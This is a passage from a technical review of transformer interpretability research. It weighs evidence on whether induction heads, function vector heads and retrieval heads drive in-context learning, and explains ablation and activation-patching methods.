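The study followed 34 transformers through training. In models with more than one layer, the difference rose from less than 0.15 nats to about 0.4 in a short window, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and then stayed level. Induction heads appeared in the same window. One-layer models showed neither change, which fits the hypothesis, since an induction head needs a previous-token head in an earlier layer. The models' predictions on the opening of the first Harry Potter book also changed in ways that copying would cause. They became better at finishing "The Dursleys", which occurs several times, and worse at predicting "Potter" after "Mrs", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" until then.

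The timing doesn't establish a cause. Olsson and colleagues note that models may learn to combine their layers in that window, which would make other mechanisms possible as well as induction heads. They changed the architecture so that each key could include information from the previous token, which lets a single layer do induction. One-layer models then showed the improvement, and deeper models showed it earlier. So induction is enough to produce a large gain, but large models may also use other mechanisms.

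The most direct evidence came from ablation. In small models without MLPs, nearly all of the token-loss difference depended on induction heads. In small models with MLPs, ablation showed that the heads contribute to the difference, but it was weaker evidence that they account for most of it, because MLPs and heads can interact. Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their full-scale models, so they relied on the timing, on examples of induction heads that also handled more abstract patterns, and on the similarity between small and large models. They described the evidence for large models as mainly correlational and the whole case as preliminary.

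### A rival: function vector heads

Yin and Steinhardt compared induction heads with function vector heads in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven Pythia models, four GPT-2 models and Llama 2 7B. They identified induction heads by their induction scores. To find function vector heads, they used a patching method from Todd and colleagues. For each task, they recorded a head's average output on correct few-shot prompts. They then shuffled the answers in the examples, as in "Greece: Beijing, China: Athens", and replaced the head's output on the shuffled prompt with the recorded average. Write $\tilde x$ for the shuffled prompt, $\bar h_t$ for the head's average output on task $t$, and $y$ for the right answer. The function vector score is the resulting gain in probability:

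$$p(y \mid \tilde x,\, do(h := \bar h_t)) - p(y \mid \tilde x)$$

The average comes from many prompts with different answers, so it can't simply contain the answer to the current prompt. A head with a high score must supply something that the prompts for a task share. Yin and Steinhardt also added up the average outputs of the top 2% of heads and inserted the sum a third of the way through the model. In most of the models, this restored most of the accuracy lost by shuffling the answers.

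The two groups of heads were largely different. When each group consisted of the top 2% of heads by its score, seven of the 12 models had no head in both groups, and the overlap in the other five was 5% to 15%. In a model with 1,024 heads, the top 2% is about 20 heads, so a 5% overlap is a single head. In the smallest model, the top 2% is only one head, so a lack of overlap there would be weak evidence that the groups differ. Function vector heads tended to be in slightly later layers than induction heads.

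The scores are nevertheless related. In most models, function vector heads were at about the 90th to 95th percentile for induction score, and induction heads ranked similarly high for function vector score. An experiment that removes more than the top few induction heads may therefore remove function vector heads too. For example, removing the 102 heads with the highest induction scores from a model with 1,024 heads is likely to remove many function vector heads, and we could mistake their effect for that of induction.

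Yin and Steinhardt dealt with this by using *ablation with exclusion*. When they removed induction heads, they skipped any head in the top 2% for function vector score and removed the next one on the list instead. They did the reverse when they removed function vector heads. They used mean ablation and varied the share of heads removed from 1% to 20%.

Without exclusion, removing induction heads reduced few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads did, and removing function vector heads reduced it even more. With exclusion, removing induction heads had about the same effect as removing random heads in models above 1 billion parameters. Removing function vector heads still reduced accuracy substantially, and the gap between the effects of removing function vector heads and induction heads widened with model size. In the 70-million-parameter model, the two kinds of heads had similar effects.

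The result was the opposite for token-loss difference. In models with about 345 million parameters or more, removing induction heads changed it more than removing function vector heads did, although the gap narrowed in larger models. In the smallest models, removing either kind had no more effect than removing random heads. Yin and Steinhardt consider the choice of measure the main reason their conclusion differs from the 2022 paper's. The 2022 paper uses "in-context learning" to mean how much extra text helps prediction, while Yin and Steinhardt use it to mean accuracy on tasks shown by examples.

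### Whether the comparison was fair

The comparison favors function vector heads because of how Yin and Steinhardt chose the two groups. They chose function vector heads because changing their output makes few-shot answers more likely, and then tested how much those heads matter for few-shot answers. They chose induction heads by where they attend on random tokens. Even if both labels are correct, we should expect heads chosen for their causal effect to matter more in a closely related test than heads chosen for their attention.

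To reduce this problem, they used different tasks for selection and testing. They randomly split 37 tasks from Todd and colleagues into 26 for computing function vector scores and 11 for measuring accuracy, then added eight new test tasks. Four of the new tasks are variations on tasks in the original collection, and the other four require the model to track which attribute belongs to which entity.

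The split rules out the simplest form of the objection, that the heads look important only because the researchers tested them on the tasks used to pick them. But the tasks on the two sides can still be similar. The original collection includes English to French and English to German, for example, and a random split can easily put one on each side. The test tasks also use the same general format, a series of input-output pairs followed by a new input, so a head that helps the model handle this format would score well on both sides. More importantly, the split doesn't change how the induction heads were chosen, so one group still comes from a causal test and the other from an attention pattern.

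The result on token-loss difference answers the objection better. Removing the induction heads hurt the prediction of ordinary text more than removing the function vector heads did, even with exclusion. If selecting by attention had merely picked out idle heads, removing them should have had little effect on any measure. The induction heads were doing something, but it contributed little to accuracy on these tasks.

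Excluding the heads already known to affect few-shot answers also makes it less surprising that removing the remaining induction heads does little. The experiment shows that a high induction score doesn't identify additional heads that matter for few-shot accuracy, but the spared heads may still use induction. Yin and Steinhardt consider the possibility that function vector heads combine induction with another mechanism. Against this, they point out that removing function vector heads outside the top 2% for induction still lowers accuracy a lot. But a head just below that cutoff can still have a much higher induction score than most.

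A fairer comparison would select both groups of heads by patching, using a copying task for induction heads and a set of few-shot tasks for function vector heads, and then test both groups on tasks unlike those used to select them. Until someone does this, the evidence that induction heads are not the main cause of few-shot accuracy is stronger than the evidence that function vector heads can fully replace them as the explanation.

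Training records also complicate the second claim. In the Pythia models, induction heads appeared at around step 1,000 of 143,000, and function vector heads at around step 16,000. Few-shot accuracy started to rise at about the time induction heads appeared, so something other than mature function vector heads must account for the early gains. Many heads that ended up as function vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training, and Yin and Steinhardt found no head that changed in the other direction. They conjecture that function vector heads develop from induction heads.

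### Ablations that support induction heads

The strongest evidence on the other side comes from Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*. They ranked the heads in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B by induction score and mean-ablated the top 1% or 3%. As a control, they ablated random heads from the same layers. InternLM2-20B is much larger than any model in the comparison above.

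In one task, the prompt labels letter sequences such as "X H X H" as "Foo" and random sequences as "Bar", and the model has to label a new sequence. Another task uses pairs of words, with pairs such as a fruit and an animal labelled "Foo" and pairs of a piece of furniture and a profession labelled "Bar". Crosbie and Shutova also tried a narrower intervention, attention knockout. They left each head in place but prevented it from attending to tokens that had followed tokens like the current one. These are the accuracies, in percent, with ten examples in the prompt:

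| Model and task | Intact | Top 1% removed | Top 1%, induction pattern blocked | Random 1% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, repeated letters | 91.3 | 59.7 | 65.3 | 85.9 |
| Llama-3-8B, word pairs | 99.4 | 96.2 | 97.3 | 99.3 |
| InternLM2-20B, repeated letters | 88.1 | 73.4 | 72.1 | 86.9 |
| InternLM2-20B, word pairs | 95.6 | 90.0 | 88.2 | 94.6 |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy, so removing about ten of Llama-3-8B's 1,024 heads eliminated most of its gain from the letter examples. The word-pair task was less affected, but removing 3% of heads still cut the model's accuracy to 69.4%, whereas removing random heads gave 98.3%.

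The damage was also fairly specific to learning from examples. Crosbie and Shutova measured how much ten examples improved accuracy over none on standard language tasks. In Llama-3-8B, removing the top 1% of heads reduced this benefit by 63.8% for recognising subjective sentences, compared with 11.8% for random heads. The reduction was 113% for film-review sentiment, so the model did worse with examples than without them. On nearly all the tasks, the ablation hurt accuracy with examples more than accuracy without them, though hate speech detection in Llama-3-8B was an exception. Random ablations showed no such pattern.

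These results are consistent with Yin and Steinhardt's ablations before exclusion, in which removing high-scoring heads also hurt few-shot accuracy. The disagreement is about the cause. Crosbie and Shutova didn't measure function vector scores, so some of the heads they removed may have mattered because those heads carried information about the task. Yin and Steinhardt didn't test either of these models, so we can't say how much of the effect this explains.

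The knockout results support the claim that these heads read from the examples, but they can't establish that the heads then copy what they read. On the letter task in Llama-3-8B, removing the heads caused 31.6 points of damage, and blocking their attention pattern accounted for 26.0 of those points, so most of the effect depends on where the heads attend. But the blocked positions for this task were labels, line breaks and colons, so a function vector head that reads the labels to identify the task would lose its input too.

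In InternLM2-20B, blocking the pattern often did more damage than removing the head. Softmax moves the blocked attention to other positions, so the head may write misleading content, whereas mean ablation would replace its output with a harmless constant.

Differences between the tasks may also explain part of the disagreement. In the letter and word tasks, the answer is one of a few labels already in the prompt, so a head can solve them by finding the right earlier label and copying it. Copying can't supply an answer like "Cairo" that isn't in the prompt. Crosbie and Shutova acknowledge that they tested whether induction heads matter but didn't test other mechanisms, and that they identified the heads by attention alone.

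### Training models to copy more

If induction heads drive few-shot learning, giving a model more of them might improve its few-shot learning. Sabry and Belz, in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tested this by inserting short copying exercises into the training text of models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. Each exercise was 20 random tokens followed by the same 20 tokens. At the start of training, an exercise preceded half of the natural texts, and this share then fell steadily to zero. Other models received reversed copies (A B C followed by C B A) or a mixture of forward and reversed copies, and a baseline received only natural text. All models of a given size used the same amount of computation.

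At the two smaller sizes, the exercises made induction activity appear in earlier layers, and slightly more of the selected heads had positive induction scores (five instead of three at 0.13 billion parameters, and eight instead of seven at 0.5 billion). At the largest size, the baseline had 12 such heads and the best model trained with exercises had six, although the paper's abstract describes the increase as reliable.

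The extra activity did not reliably improve performance. On 14 standard few-shot benchmarks, average scores at each model size were almost the same, for example 24.2 for the largest baseline and 24.3 for the best alternative. On 19 simpler tasks, such as choosing an item from a list or changing the case of a letter, the smaller models again did about equally well, but the largest baseline clearly outperformed the models trained with exercises.

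Sabry and Belz then removed the heads with the highest induction scores in each layer and measured the relative change in average accuracy on those 19 tasks. The figures in brackets show the change when the same number of random heads were removed instead.

| Training text | 0.13B | 0.5B | 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural only | −22.6% (+17.0%) | −14.6% (−4.2%) | −19.5% (−4.0%) |
| With forward copies | −4.9% (+7.3%) | −10.3% (+3.8%) | −14.5% (−2.6%) |
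| With reversed copies | −5.3% (+5.3%) | −8.3% (−1.2%) | −12.9% (+0.7%) |
| With both | −19.2% (0.0%) | −12.5% (0.0%) | −8.7% (−4.0%) |

At every size, the model trained only on natural text lost the most. So models with more visible induction activity didn't necessarily depend on it more. Sabry and Belz suggest that the exercises create several heads that can substitute for one another, but they did not test this by removing larger groups of heads.

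The table's results warrant some caution. Removing random heads from the smallest baseline improved its accuracy by 17%, which suggests that the measurements at that size are noisy. The study selects the top 2% of heads in each layer, with a minimum of one. Because no layer has more than 24 heads, this means one head per layer. In the largest baseline, only 12 of the 30 selected heads had a positive induction score, so some of the damage may come from removing heads that don't do induction. The study also doesn't control for function vector heads. It still supports the claim that some of the selected heads matter for simple few-shot tasks, many of which involve selecting something from the input.

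### Training models to copy less

The opposite intervention is more informative about whether models need induction heads to learn from examples. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) trained two 1-billion-parameter models on the same text. For one of them, they left out of the training loss every token that a model could predict by induction, meaning every token that completed a pair of adjacent tokens already seen in the context. This removed 31.7% of the tokens from the loss, so training did much less to teach that model to copy.

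It did copy much less. Its accuracy at continuing a repeated random sequence was 66% lower than the ordinary model's, and only one of its 128 heads ever exceeded 0.8 on the induction score, compared with 12 in the ordinary model. To check that this didn't come from training on fewer tokens, Şahin and colleagues trained a third model with the same number of tokens omitted at random. After 5,000 steps, the third model continued random sequences correctly 93.5% of the time, compared with 93.7% for the ordinary model and 13.3% for the model with reduced copying.

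Şahin and colleagues then tested few-shot learning on 34 tasks that require a new answer, such as naming a capital or putting a verb into the past tense. The model with reduced copying averaged 19.5% accuracy, and the ordinary one averaged 20.6%. On capitals, the model with reduced copying scored higher, 42.3% against 29.6%. Function vector heads still developed in it and mattered for these tasks.

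The averages hide large losses on tasks with few possible answers. On sentiment, where the right label usually occurs among the examples, the ordinary model scored 64.6% and the model with reduced copying scored 17.4%. When Şahin and colleagues used only examples whose label differed from the correct answer to the test item, the scores were 2.7% and 36.8%. With two labels, every example then has the wrong label for the test item, so a model that copies does badly. Still, the reversal shows how much of an apparent ability to learn a task can come from repeating labels in the prompt. This is a reason to be cautious about the label tasks Crosbie and Shutova used.

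Performance also fell on tasks that do require an item from the input. In a task that involved choosing the first of three words, the ordinary model was right 94.9% of the time, and the model with reduced copying was right 19.1% of the time.

This experiment also helps explain why token-loss difference and few-shot accuracy gave opposite results. The ordinary model showed the familiar sudden rise in token-loss difference, while the model with reduced copying did not. When Şahin and colleagues counted only tokens that couldn't be predicted by copying, the rise disappeared from the ordinary model too, and the reduced-copying model did at least as well. Token-loss difference, the measure that first connected induction heads to in-context learning, was therefore mostly measuring copying.

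The results count against the strong version of Yin and Steinhardt's conjecture, that function vector heads can develop only after the usual burst of induction heads. They don't exclude a weaker version, because some induction-like heads remained. A stricter variant, which also omitted tokens predictable from similar pairs, lowered average accuracy to 10.9%. It omitted more than half of all tokens, so the drop could come from less copying or from losing other useful training. The main comparison used one random seed, but two further runs and a pair of larger models showed similar trends.

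### What remains of the label

The claim that induction heads support copying has held up in larger models. Bajaj and colleagues gave models a few-shot prompt in which lists of 14 letters were each followed by an exact copy, and had them copy a new list. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the probability of moving from one letter to the next in the right order was 0.98. It fell to 0.28 after they removed the 50 heads with the highest induction scores, but only to 0.90 after they removed 50 others. Removing 100 heads lowered it to 0.12 for the highest-scoring heads and 0.21 for others, so removing that many breaks the task almost regardless of which ones are chosen. The models learned from examples in a literal sense, but the examples showed only copying, and the study tested no other few-shot task.

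Even copying doesn't depend entirely on induction heads. Saldaña Ulloa (2026), in *Reading Without a Reader*, zeroed the top induction head in each of several small models and measured the effect on completing a repeated pattern. The effect was clearly larger than for 24 random heads in OPT-125M, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, but weak or indistinguishable from chance in the GPT-2 family, even though every model had a head with an induction score of at least 0.869.

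Zeroing the whole MLP in the same layer had at least as large an effect as zeroing the head. In Pythia-70M, zeroing the MLP lowered the copying measure by 2.16, and zeroing the head lowered it by 1.41. A large drop after removing the head therefore can't establish that attention is the main contributor. The MLP doesn't necessarily perform the copying, since an MLP block is much bigger than one head and later parts of the model may need its output for general reasons. Saldaña Ulloa accordingly claims only that induction circuits have a causal role in this kind of in-context learning.

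The broader claim that induction heads drive few-shot learning should now be limited to tasks in which the model can use something it copies from the prompt. For tasks that require a new answer, the evidence favours function vector heads in models above 1 billion parameters, subject to the reservations about selection already described. The original claim about token-loss difference has held up better, but mainly because that measure depends so heavily on copying.

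A high induction score doesn't show that an individual head copies. Şahin and colleagues took the ten heads with the highest scores in each model and replaced their outputs at the final position with averages, one head at a time. They found that two of the ten heads in the ordinary model, and six of the ten in the model with reduced copying, lowered the probability of the token they should have copied. Someone looking only at attention patterns would label all of these heads "induction heads", although they have the opposite effect on the answer from the one the label implies.

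## Retrieval heads: how attention-based labels fared under ablation

"Retrieval head" is the closest label in common use to "lookup head". Wu and colleagues credit a head with a hit when its most-attended token lies in the hidden sentence, the needle, and matches the token the model is generating. Ma and Okazaki (2026), in *From Interpretability to Performance*, describe a hit as the head copying and pasting the token, although the rule doesn't measure what the head writes.

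Between 45% and 73% of the heads in each model had a score of zero, meaning they never hit a needle token. In a long-context version of Llama 2 7B, 12 heads hit at least one needle token in every context tested. Weaker heads responded only to parts of a needle. When the needle was a recommendation to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park, some heads hit only the words about the sandwich and others only the words about the park.

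### Masking the detected heads

Wu and colleagues tested the label on new needles by masking increasing numbers of the highest-scoring heads. With 50 heads masked, about 5% of the total, every model scored below 50 out of 100, while masking random heads had a much smaller effect. Without the strongest heads, the models returned only part of the needle, and with more heads masked they invented an answer, such as a visit to the Golden Gate Bridge. Masking retrieval heads also lowered the F1 score on questions about recent news articles by as much as 23.1%, while masking random heads made no significant difference.

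*Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (Bayram, 2026) ran a similar test with a simpler detector. The needle was a passphrase of five random characters, which no model could have learned in training. The detector counted how often a head's highest attention weight fell in the needle when the model was about to answer, whether or not the attended token matched the model's output. Bayram then set the outputs of the detected heads to zero and measured how often the model gave the exact passphrase.

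| Model | Heads removed | Intact model | Without detected heads | Without as many random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 87 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 58 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 1.00 |

The effects are large and the controls are clean, so on this task attention identified a group of heads that the models need. The score exaggerates the contrast somewhat, since one wrong character counts as a complete failure. In Qwen2.5-7B, more than half of the answers were still correct after ablation, either because the detector missed some of the heads that matter or because other heads compensated.

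The result doesn't extend to each head in the group. Bayram also tried a stricter detector, which measures attention to the needle from the answer's own tokens. Both detectors selected only 47% of the heads that either one selected in OLMo-2-7B, and only 22% in Qwen2.5-7B. Whether a head counts as a retrieval head can therefore depend on which attention-based definition is used.

### Questions that need the meaning of the passage

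Wu and colleagues' rule suits the task of repeating a passphrase, because the word to attend to is also the word to generate. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, examined a case where the two differ. They used NoLiMa, a benchmark whose questions require the model to understand the needle instead of matching its words. In their illustration, a head attends to "Eiffel Tower" and pushes the output toward "Yuki", the name that answers the question. The head can do this if earlier layers have already added the name to the vector at "Eiffel Tower". It scores nothing under the rule, because the two tokens don't match. The highest retrieval score of any head was 0.97 on ordinary needles and 0.03 on NoLiMa, below the usual threshold of 0.1.

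Their alternative, logit-contribution scoring, measures how much a head writes toward the answer. It takes each position's contribution $c_{ij}$, the attention weight times the transformed value vector, and projects it onto the unembedding direction $u_y$ of the correct token. For a needle of $n$ tokens in a context of $N$, the score at one step is

$$S = \sum_{j \in \text{needle}} u_y \cdot c_{ij} \;-\; \frac{n}{N-n} \sum_{j \notin \text{needle}} u_y \cdot c_{ij}$$

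The subtracted term is the average contribution of an equally long stretch of other text. In an invented example from the paper, a needle of 12 tokens adds 4.7 to the answer's logit. The other 2,988 positions add 58.3 in total, but only 0.23 per 12 tokens, so $S$ is 4.47. A head that raises the answer's logit equally from every position scores zero. The final score averages $S$ over the steps where the model generated a correct answer token.

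Gema and colleagues ranked the heads of six models in several ways, disabled the top 50, and tested the models on 800 new questions. They scored the answers with ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with the correct answer on a scale from 0 to 1. With no heads disabled, Qwen3-8B scored 0.401.

| How they chose the 50 heads in Qwen3-8B | ROUGE-L afterwards |
|---|---|
| Logit contribution | 0.000 |
| Attention to the needle compared with other text | 0.148 |
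| Wu and colleagues' score on ordinary needles | 0.292 |
| Wu and colleagues' score on NoLiMa | 0.337 |

Disabling up to 50 random heads left performance between 0.358 and 0.402. The heads that Wu and colleagues' rule selects on ordinary needles thus mattered more than random ones, but the model kept most of its performance without them.

The second row is a control that uses the same formula as logit-contribution scoring but replaces $u_y \cdot c_{ij}$ with the attention weight $a_{ij}$. Its result was about halfway between those of the two main methods, so a good part of the older rule's failure came from how it used attention rather than from relying on attention at all. The older rule counts only the most-attended token and requires a match, while the control adds up all the attention on the needle.

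Selecting heads by logit contribution, which accounts for what a head writes, worked better than selecting them by attention alone in some models but not in others. In Qwen3-32B, disabling the top 50 heads left a score of 0.077 when they were selected by logit contribution and 0.346 when they were selected by attention. Logit contribution also did better in Gemma-3-12B, but the two methods were about equal in Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3.1-32B. Attention did better in Gemma-3-27B, where disabling 20 heads left a score of 0.118, compared with 0.369 for logit contribution.

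The reversal may occur because logit-contribution scoring, like other projections onto the unembedding, misses content that later layers convert into the answer. Gema and colleagues repeated the Gemma-3-27B test with a tuned lens, a learned linear map that approximates what later layers do. The tuned lens closed much of the gap when they disabled many heads, but it made the choice of the first few heads worse, so the reversal remains partly unexplained.

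Evidence for individual logit-contribution heads was also weak. When Gema and colleagues ranked heads again by patching them one at a time, the new top ten shared two heads with the logit-contribution top ten in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B. They therefore treat the 50 heads as important collectively, without assuming that each one matters.

### Changing the query or removing the output

These experiments did not remove the heads' outputs. Gema and colleagues replaced each head's query at every position with its average over 50 prompts, and left $W_V$ and $W_O$ alone. (An appendix describes setting the queries to zero instead.) To see what this changes, write $w_j = W_O W_V x_j$ for what the head would write if it attended only to position $j$, and $\bar w$ for the average of $w_j$ over all positions. Because attention weights sum to one, the head's output is

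$$h_i = \bar w + \sum_j a_{ij}\,(w_j - \bar w)$$

The first term is what the head would write if it attended to everything equally, and the second is the change due to selective attention. If a new query makes the weights equal, the second term vanishes and the head still writes $\bar w$. Setting the output to zero removes both terms.

Replacing a head's query with an average query and zeroing its output test different claims. Retrieval means picking out one passage from many, so replacing the query tests the label more directly. Zeroing the output tests whether the model depends on any part of that output, including a constant unrelated to retrieval. However, replacing the query seldom makes the attention weights exactly equal, so the head may still write something misleading from whichever tokens match the average query.

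It also affects how Gema and colleagues answered the objection that their test was circular. They had chosen heads that write toward the answer, so disabling them might lower the answer's logit whether or not the heads retrieve anything. To check this, they disabled the 50 heads with the most negative scores, which they say also contribute strongly to the answer but from outside the needle. Performance stayed close to normal, and they concluded that the source of the contribution matters.

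This check is weaker than it looks. If a head contributes by attending broadly to the surrounding text, most of its contribution is in $\bar w$, and replacing its query doesn't remove that part. A head can also get a negative score by attending to the needle and lowering the answer's logit, as a copy-suppression head would, and disabling that head should help the model. A stronger test would zero the outputs of heads that raise the answer's logit as much as the top 50 do, but by attending to text outside the needle.

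### Heads that point and heads that write

Park, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Heads That Write, Not Just Point*, zeroed heads' outputs because a head with an altered query still produces output. They studied models that process text and images together. Each prompt contained five or six photographs and a question about one of them, such as the one with a zebra. In that example, they examined every head at the last mention of "zebra".

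A pointer head gives the right photograph more total attention than any other photograph. The best pointer head in each of four models did so in 87% to 92% of prompts, compared with 18% by chance. Park and colleagues looked for writer heads by training a small program for each head to identify the right photograph among 1,200 from that head's output alone. For the best heads, the program was right 47% to 60% of the time.

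Each model has 1,152 heads. The 100 best pointers and the 100 best writers had 35 to 47 heads in common. Two unrelated lists of that length would share about nine, so pointing is a useful clue to writing, but more than half of the best pointers were not among the best writers.

Park and colleagues then zeroed heads while the models answered questions such as "In the image that contains a sofa, is there a bottle?" Across the four models, removing heads on both lists had the most consistent effect. Removing heads that only write did about as little damage as removing random heads, so the models apparently make little use of what the trained programs could read from them. Removing heads that only point also resembled random removal in Qwen3-VL-8B, but in InternVL3.5-8B it did at least as much damage as removing heads on both lists, with five or more images and 25 or 30 heads removed.

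The difference was clearest in a fifth model, LLaVA-OneVision-7B. These are the changes in accuracy relative to removing the same number of random heads, with two images in the prompt. The intact model's accuracy was 76.1%, and chance is 50%.

| Heads removed | Point and write | Only point | Only write |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −12.3 points | −1.1 points | −0.3 points |
| 10 | −18.0 points | −9.4 points | −0.5 points |
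| 30 | −21.3 points | −13.2 points | −1.7 points |

The first group's advantage may come partly from better pointing. Park and colleagues removed pointers in order of rank, and the strongest pointers tend to be on both lists. In InternVL3.5-8B, the first five heads on both lists rank 1, 2, 3, 4 and 7 for pointing, while the first five that only point rank 5, 6, 12, 13 and 15. To isolate the effect of writing, we would need to compare heads that point equally well.

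### When the control heads do damage

Removing random heads did no harm in Bayram's masking test, but in Mistral-7B a milder intervention reduced recall far more when applied to undetected heads than to detected ones. Most current models encode position by rotating parts of each query and key, some quickly and some slowly, and the slow parts help a head relate distant tokens. Bayram zeroed the slowest 16 of each head's 128 dimensions in half of the detected heads, and recall fell by 0.14 from a perfect score. Doing the same to an equal number of undetected heads in the same layers reduced recall to zero.

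The simpler detector had probably missed heads that Mistral-7B relies on, which then ended up in the control group. That would explain this result without implying that retrieval heads matter less for retrieval than other heads. When Bayram chose the heads with the stricter detector, ablating the detected heads reduced recall to zero, while ablating the control heads left it at 1.00. The size of the damage also varied considerably between runs. In a repeat with the simpler detector, ablating the control heads left recall at 0.585 instead of zero.

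Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads*, inserted a six-digit number into long videos, either spoken or shown on screen. They scored each head by its attention from the question to the number, minus the same measure for an uninformative question. In Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, removing the top-scoring 5% of heads reduced accuracy on spoken numbers from 98.3% to zero, while removing random heads from the same layers reduced it only to 96.9%. Control heads can make smaller effects harder to interpret.

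On eight broader benchmarks, Wang, Li and colleagues report the effect as a difference,

$$E = \text{score without random heads} - \text{score without selected heads}$$

For ten heads selected for finding images, $E$ was −5.2 percentage points on a counting benchmark in SALMONN Pro 4B, meaning the model did worse without random heads than without the selected ones. We can't tell from $E$ alone whether removing the random heads did harm or removing the selected heads helped, and an effect of this size may be noise.

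In *HeadMem*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) selected heads by how strongly each one attends from a question to its answer in a long text. Masking these heads in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B hurt long-context reading far more than masking random heads in the same layers. This supports the selection, but masking the random heads may also have done some damage.

### How well attention predicts importance on different tasks

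Tasks other than the needle test depend on retrieval to different degrees. Wu and colleagues masked retrieval heads in Mistral-7B-Instruct on tests of general knowledge, mathematics and questions that combine several facts. Masking made little difference when the model had to answer at once, presumably because it relied on what it had learned in training. Masking lowered performance when the model wrote out its reasoning first, because it then had to refer to the question and its earlier steps. We can therefore infer little about a head's importance on a task from its retrieval score unless we know how the model is solving that task.

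Gema and colleagues compared their logit-contribution heads with the attention-based heads from Wu and colleagues' rule on two further benchmarks. On MuSiQue, which requires facts from several paragraphs, disabling the 50 logit-contribution heads reduced Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 0.55 to 0.08, but disabling the attention-based heads did more damage in both Gemma models and OLMo-3.1-32B. BABILong requires the model to follow an object through a story that mentions many locations repeatedly. Disabling the logit-contribution heads lowered accuracy in all six models, while disabling the attention-based heads slightly raised it in three.

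| Task | How well attention identifies heads that matter |
|---|---|
| Repeating a hidden passage | Well for groups of heads, less reliably for single heads |
| Combining facts from several paragraphs | Well in some models, and sometimes better than logit contribution |
| Following an object through a story | Poorly with Wu and colleagues' rule |
| Answering from a passage's meaning | Poorly with Wu and colleagues' rule, better with total attention on the passage |
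| Choosing the right image | Fairly well if the head's output also identifies the image, inconsistently otherwise |

Researchers can also search for retrieval heads without using attention. In *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?*, Kadir, Hossain and colleagues (2026) had five models copy an internet address or domain name from a record in the prompt. They zeroed each head in turn and measured the drop in the answer's log-probability. They kept only heads whose removal hurt copying more than it hurt, on average, three comparison tasks, such as naming the record's category. After patching tests and a further filter, one to nine heads remained in each model.

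This procedure starts with causal evidence, which an attention-based label lacks, but it requires at least one extra run of the model for every head and prompt. To catch heads whose work other heads take over after ablation, Kadir and colleagues ran a second search that removed heads cumulatively, choosing at each step the head whose removal did the most additional damage. If the task involves copying, attention scores take little compute and can shorten the list of heads to test in a large model.

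### What a pointing head is good for

A head can be useful because it points accurately, even if the model hardly relies on it. In all four of Park and colleagues' main models, the best pointer was head L21H10. When they gave the models ten images and simply took the one to which this head attended most, it was the right image 79% to 84% of the time. CLIP and SigLIP, two widely used programs for matching images with text, found it 57% and 65% of the time. The head has the advantage of seeing the question in context, so this isn't a comparison of equals. Still, the models themselves answered only 66% to 68% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, so their attention often located the right image even when their answer was wrong. (L21H10 is also among the best writers, so it isn't an example of an idle head.)

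Ma and colleagues built a search tool on the same principle. It stores compressed keys from 16 heads of Llama-3.1-8B as the model reads a long document. For each question, it uses the heads' attention to choose 2,048 tokens for the model to read again. With documents of 128,000 tokens, those tokens contained the answer for 80.9% of development questions, compared with 69.3% for BM25, a standard word-matching method. The stored keys take up 290 times less memory than the model's usual record of the document.

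A head is good enough for a search tool if it points to the right passage, which we can check by counting how often it does. The compression systems mentioned earlier have a stricter requirement, because they use head labels to decide what to delete from the model's own memory, and the model then has to answer from what is left.

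## Moving activations between prompts to test what a head carries

Ablation can show that a model depends on a head's output without showing what that output contains. Activation patching is better suited to testing the contents. If head 7 carries the looked-up colour, copying its output from a prompt about a blue bike into a prompt about a green one should make the model more likely to answer "blue".

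### One swap on a lookup prompt

The test takes three runs of the model:

1. Run "Ana has the red bike. Ben has the blue bike. Ben's bike is" and save head 7's output at the last position.
2. Change one fact, so that Ben has the green bike, and record the model's answer.
3. Run the changed prompt again with head 7's saved output in place of its new one, and measure how far the answer moves from "green" toward "blue".

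Let $D$ be the logit of "blue" minus the logit of "green". The swap restores this share of the difference between the two prompts:

$$\frac{D_{\text{patched}} - D_{\text{changed}}}{D_{\text{original}} - D_{\text{changed}}}$$

Suppose $D$ is 4 on the original prompt, −4 on the changed one and −1 after the swap. The swap restored 3/8 of the difference. The model still answers "green", so someone who counted only changed answers would record no effect.

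The two prompts have the same layout and the same question, so the swap can reveal only components that respond to the colour of Ben's bike. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) stress in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that the choice of second prompt determines what the experiment traces. We could instead keep the same list and ask about Ana's bike, which changes the entry the model has to select. A lookup head should respond to both changes, while a head that always copies the last colour responds only to the first.

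### Restoring a value or corrupting it

The three runs above restore head 7's original output in a changed prompt to test sufficiency, or whether that output is enough to bring back "blue". We can also insert the "green" output into the original run to test necessity, or whether the answer "blue" depends on the original output. This second test is a form of resample ablation in which the replacement comes from a prompt that differs in one chosen fact.

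The two directions can give opposite results, as Heimersheim and Nanda show with a pair of components that feed a third:

| Arrangement | Restore one component | Corrupt one component |
|---|---|---|
| Both components must be right | No effect | The model loses the answer |
| Either component is enough | The model recovers the answer | No effect |

Restoring redundant heads one at a time therefore shows that each can supply the answer, even though each looks idle when we ablate or corrupt it alone.

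This kind of sufficiency is limited, because a restored output already includes the work of earlier components. Heimersheim and Nanda describe an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron combines the two words. Restoring the neuron alone brings back "Prize", although the circuit also depends on the head. Likewise, restoring head 7 might bring back "blue" even if an earlier head did all the searching.

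### Path patching

An ordinary swap at head 7 affects every later component that reads its output. Path patching limits the change to one route. Wang and colleagues chose a sending head and a receiving component and ran the original prompt with the sender's output taken from the other prompt and every other attention head held at its original output. They saved the value the receiver computed, then ran the original prompt again with only the receiver set to that value.

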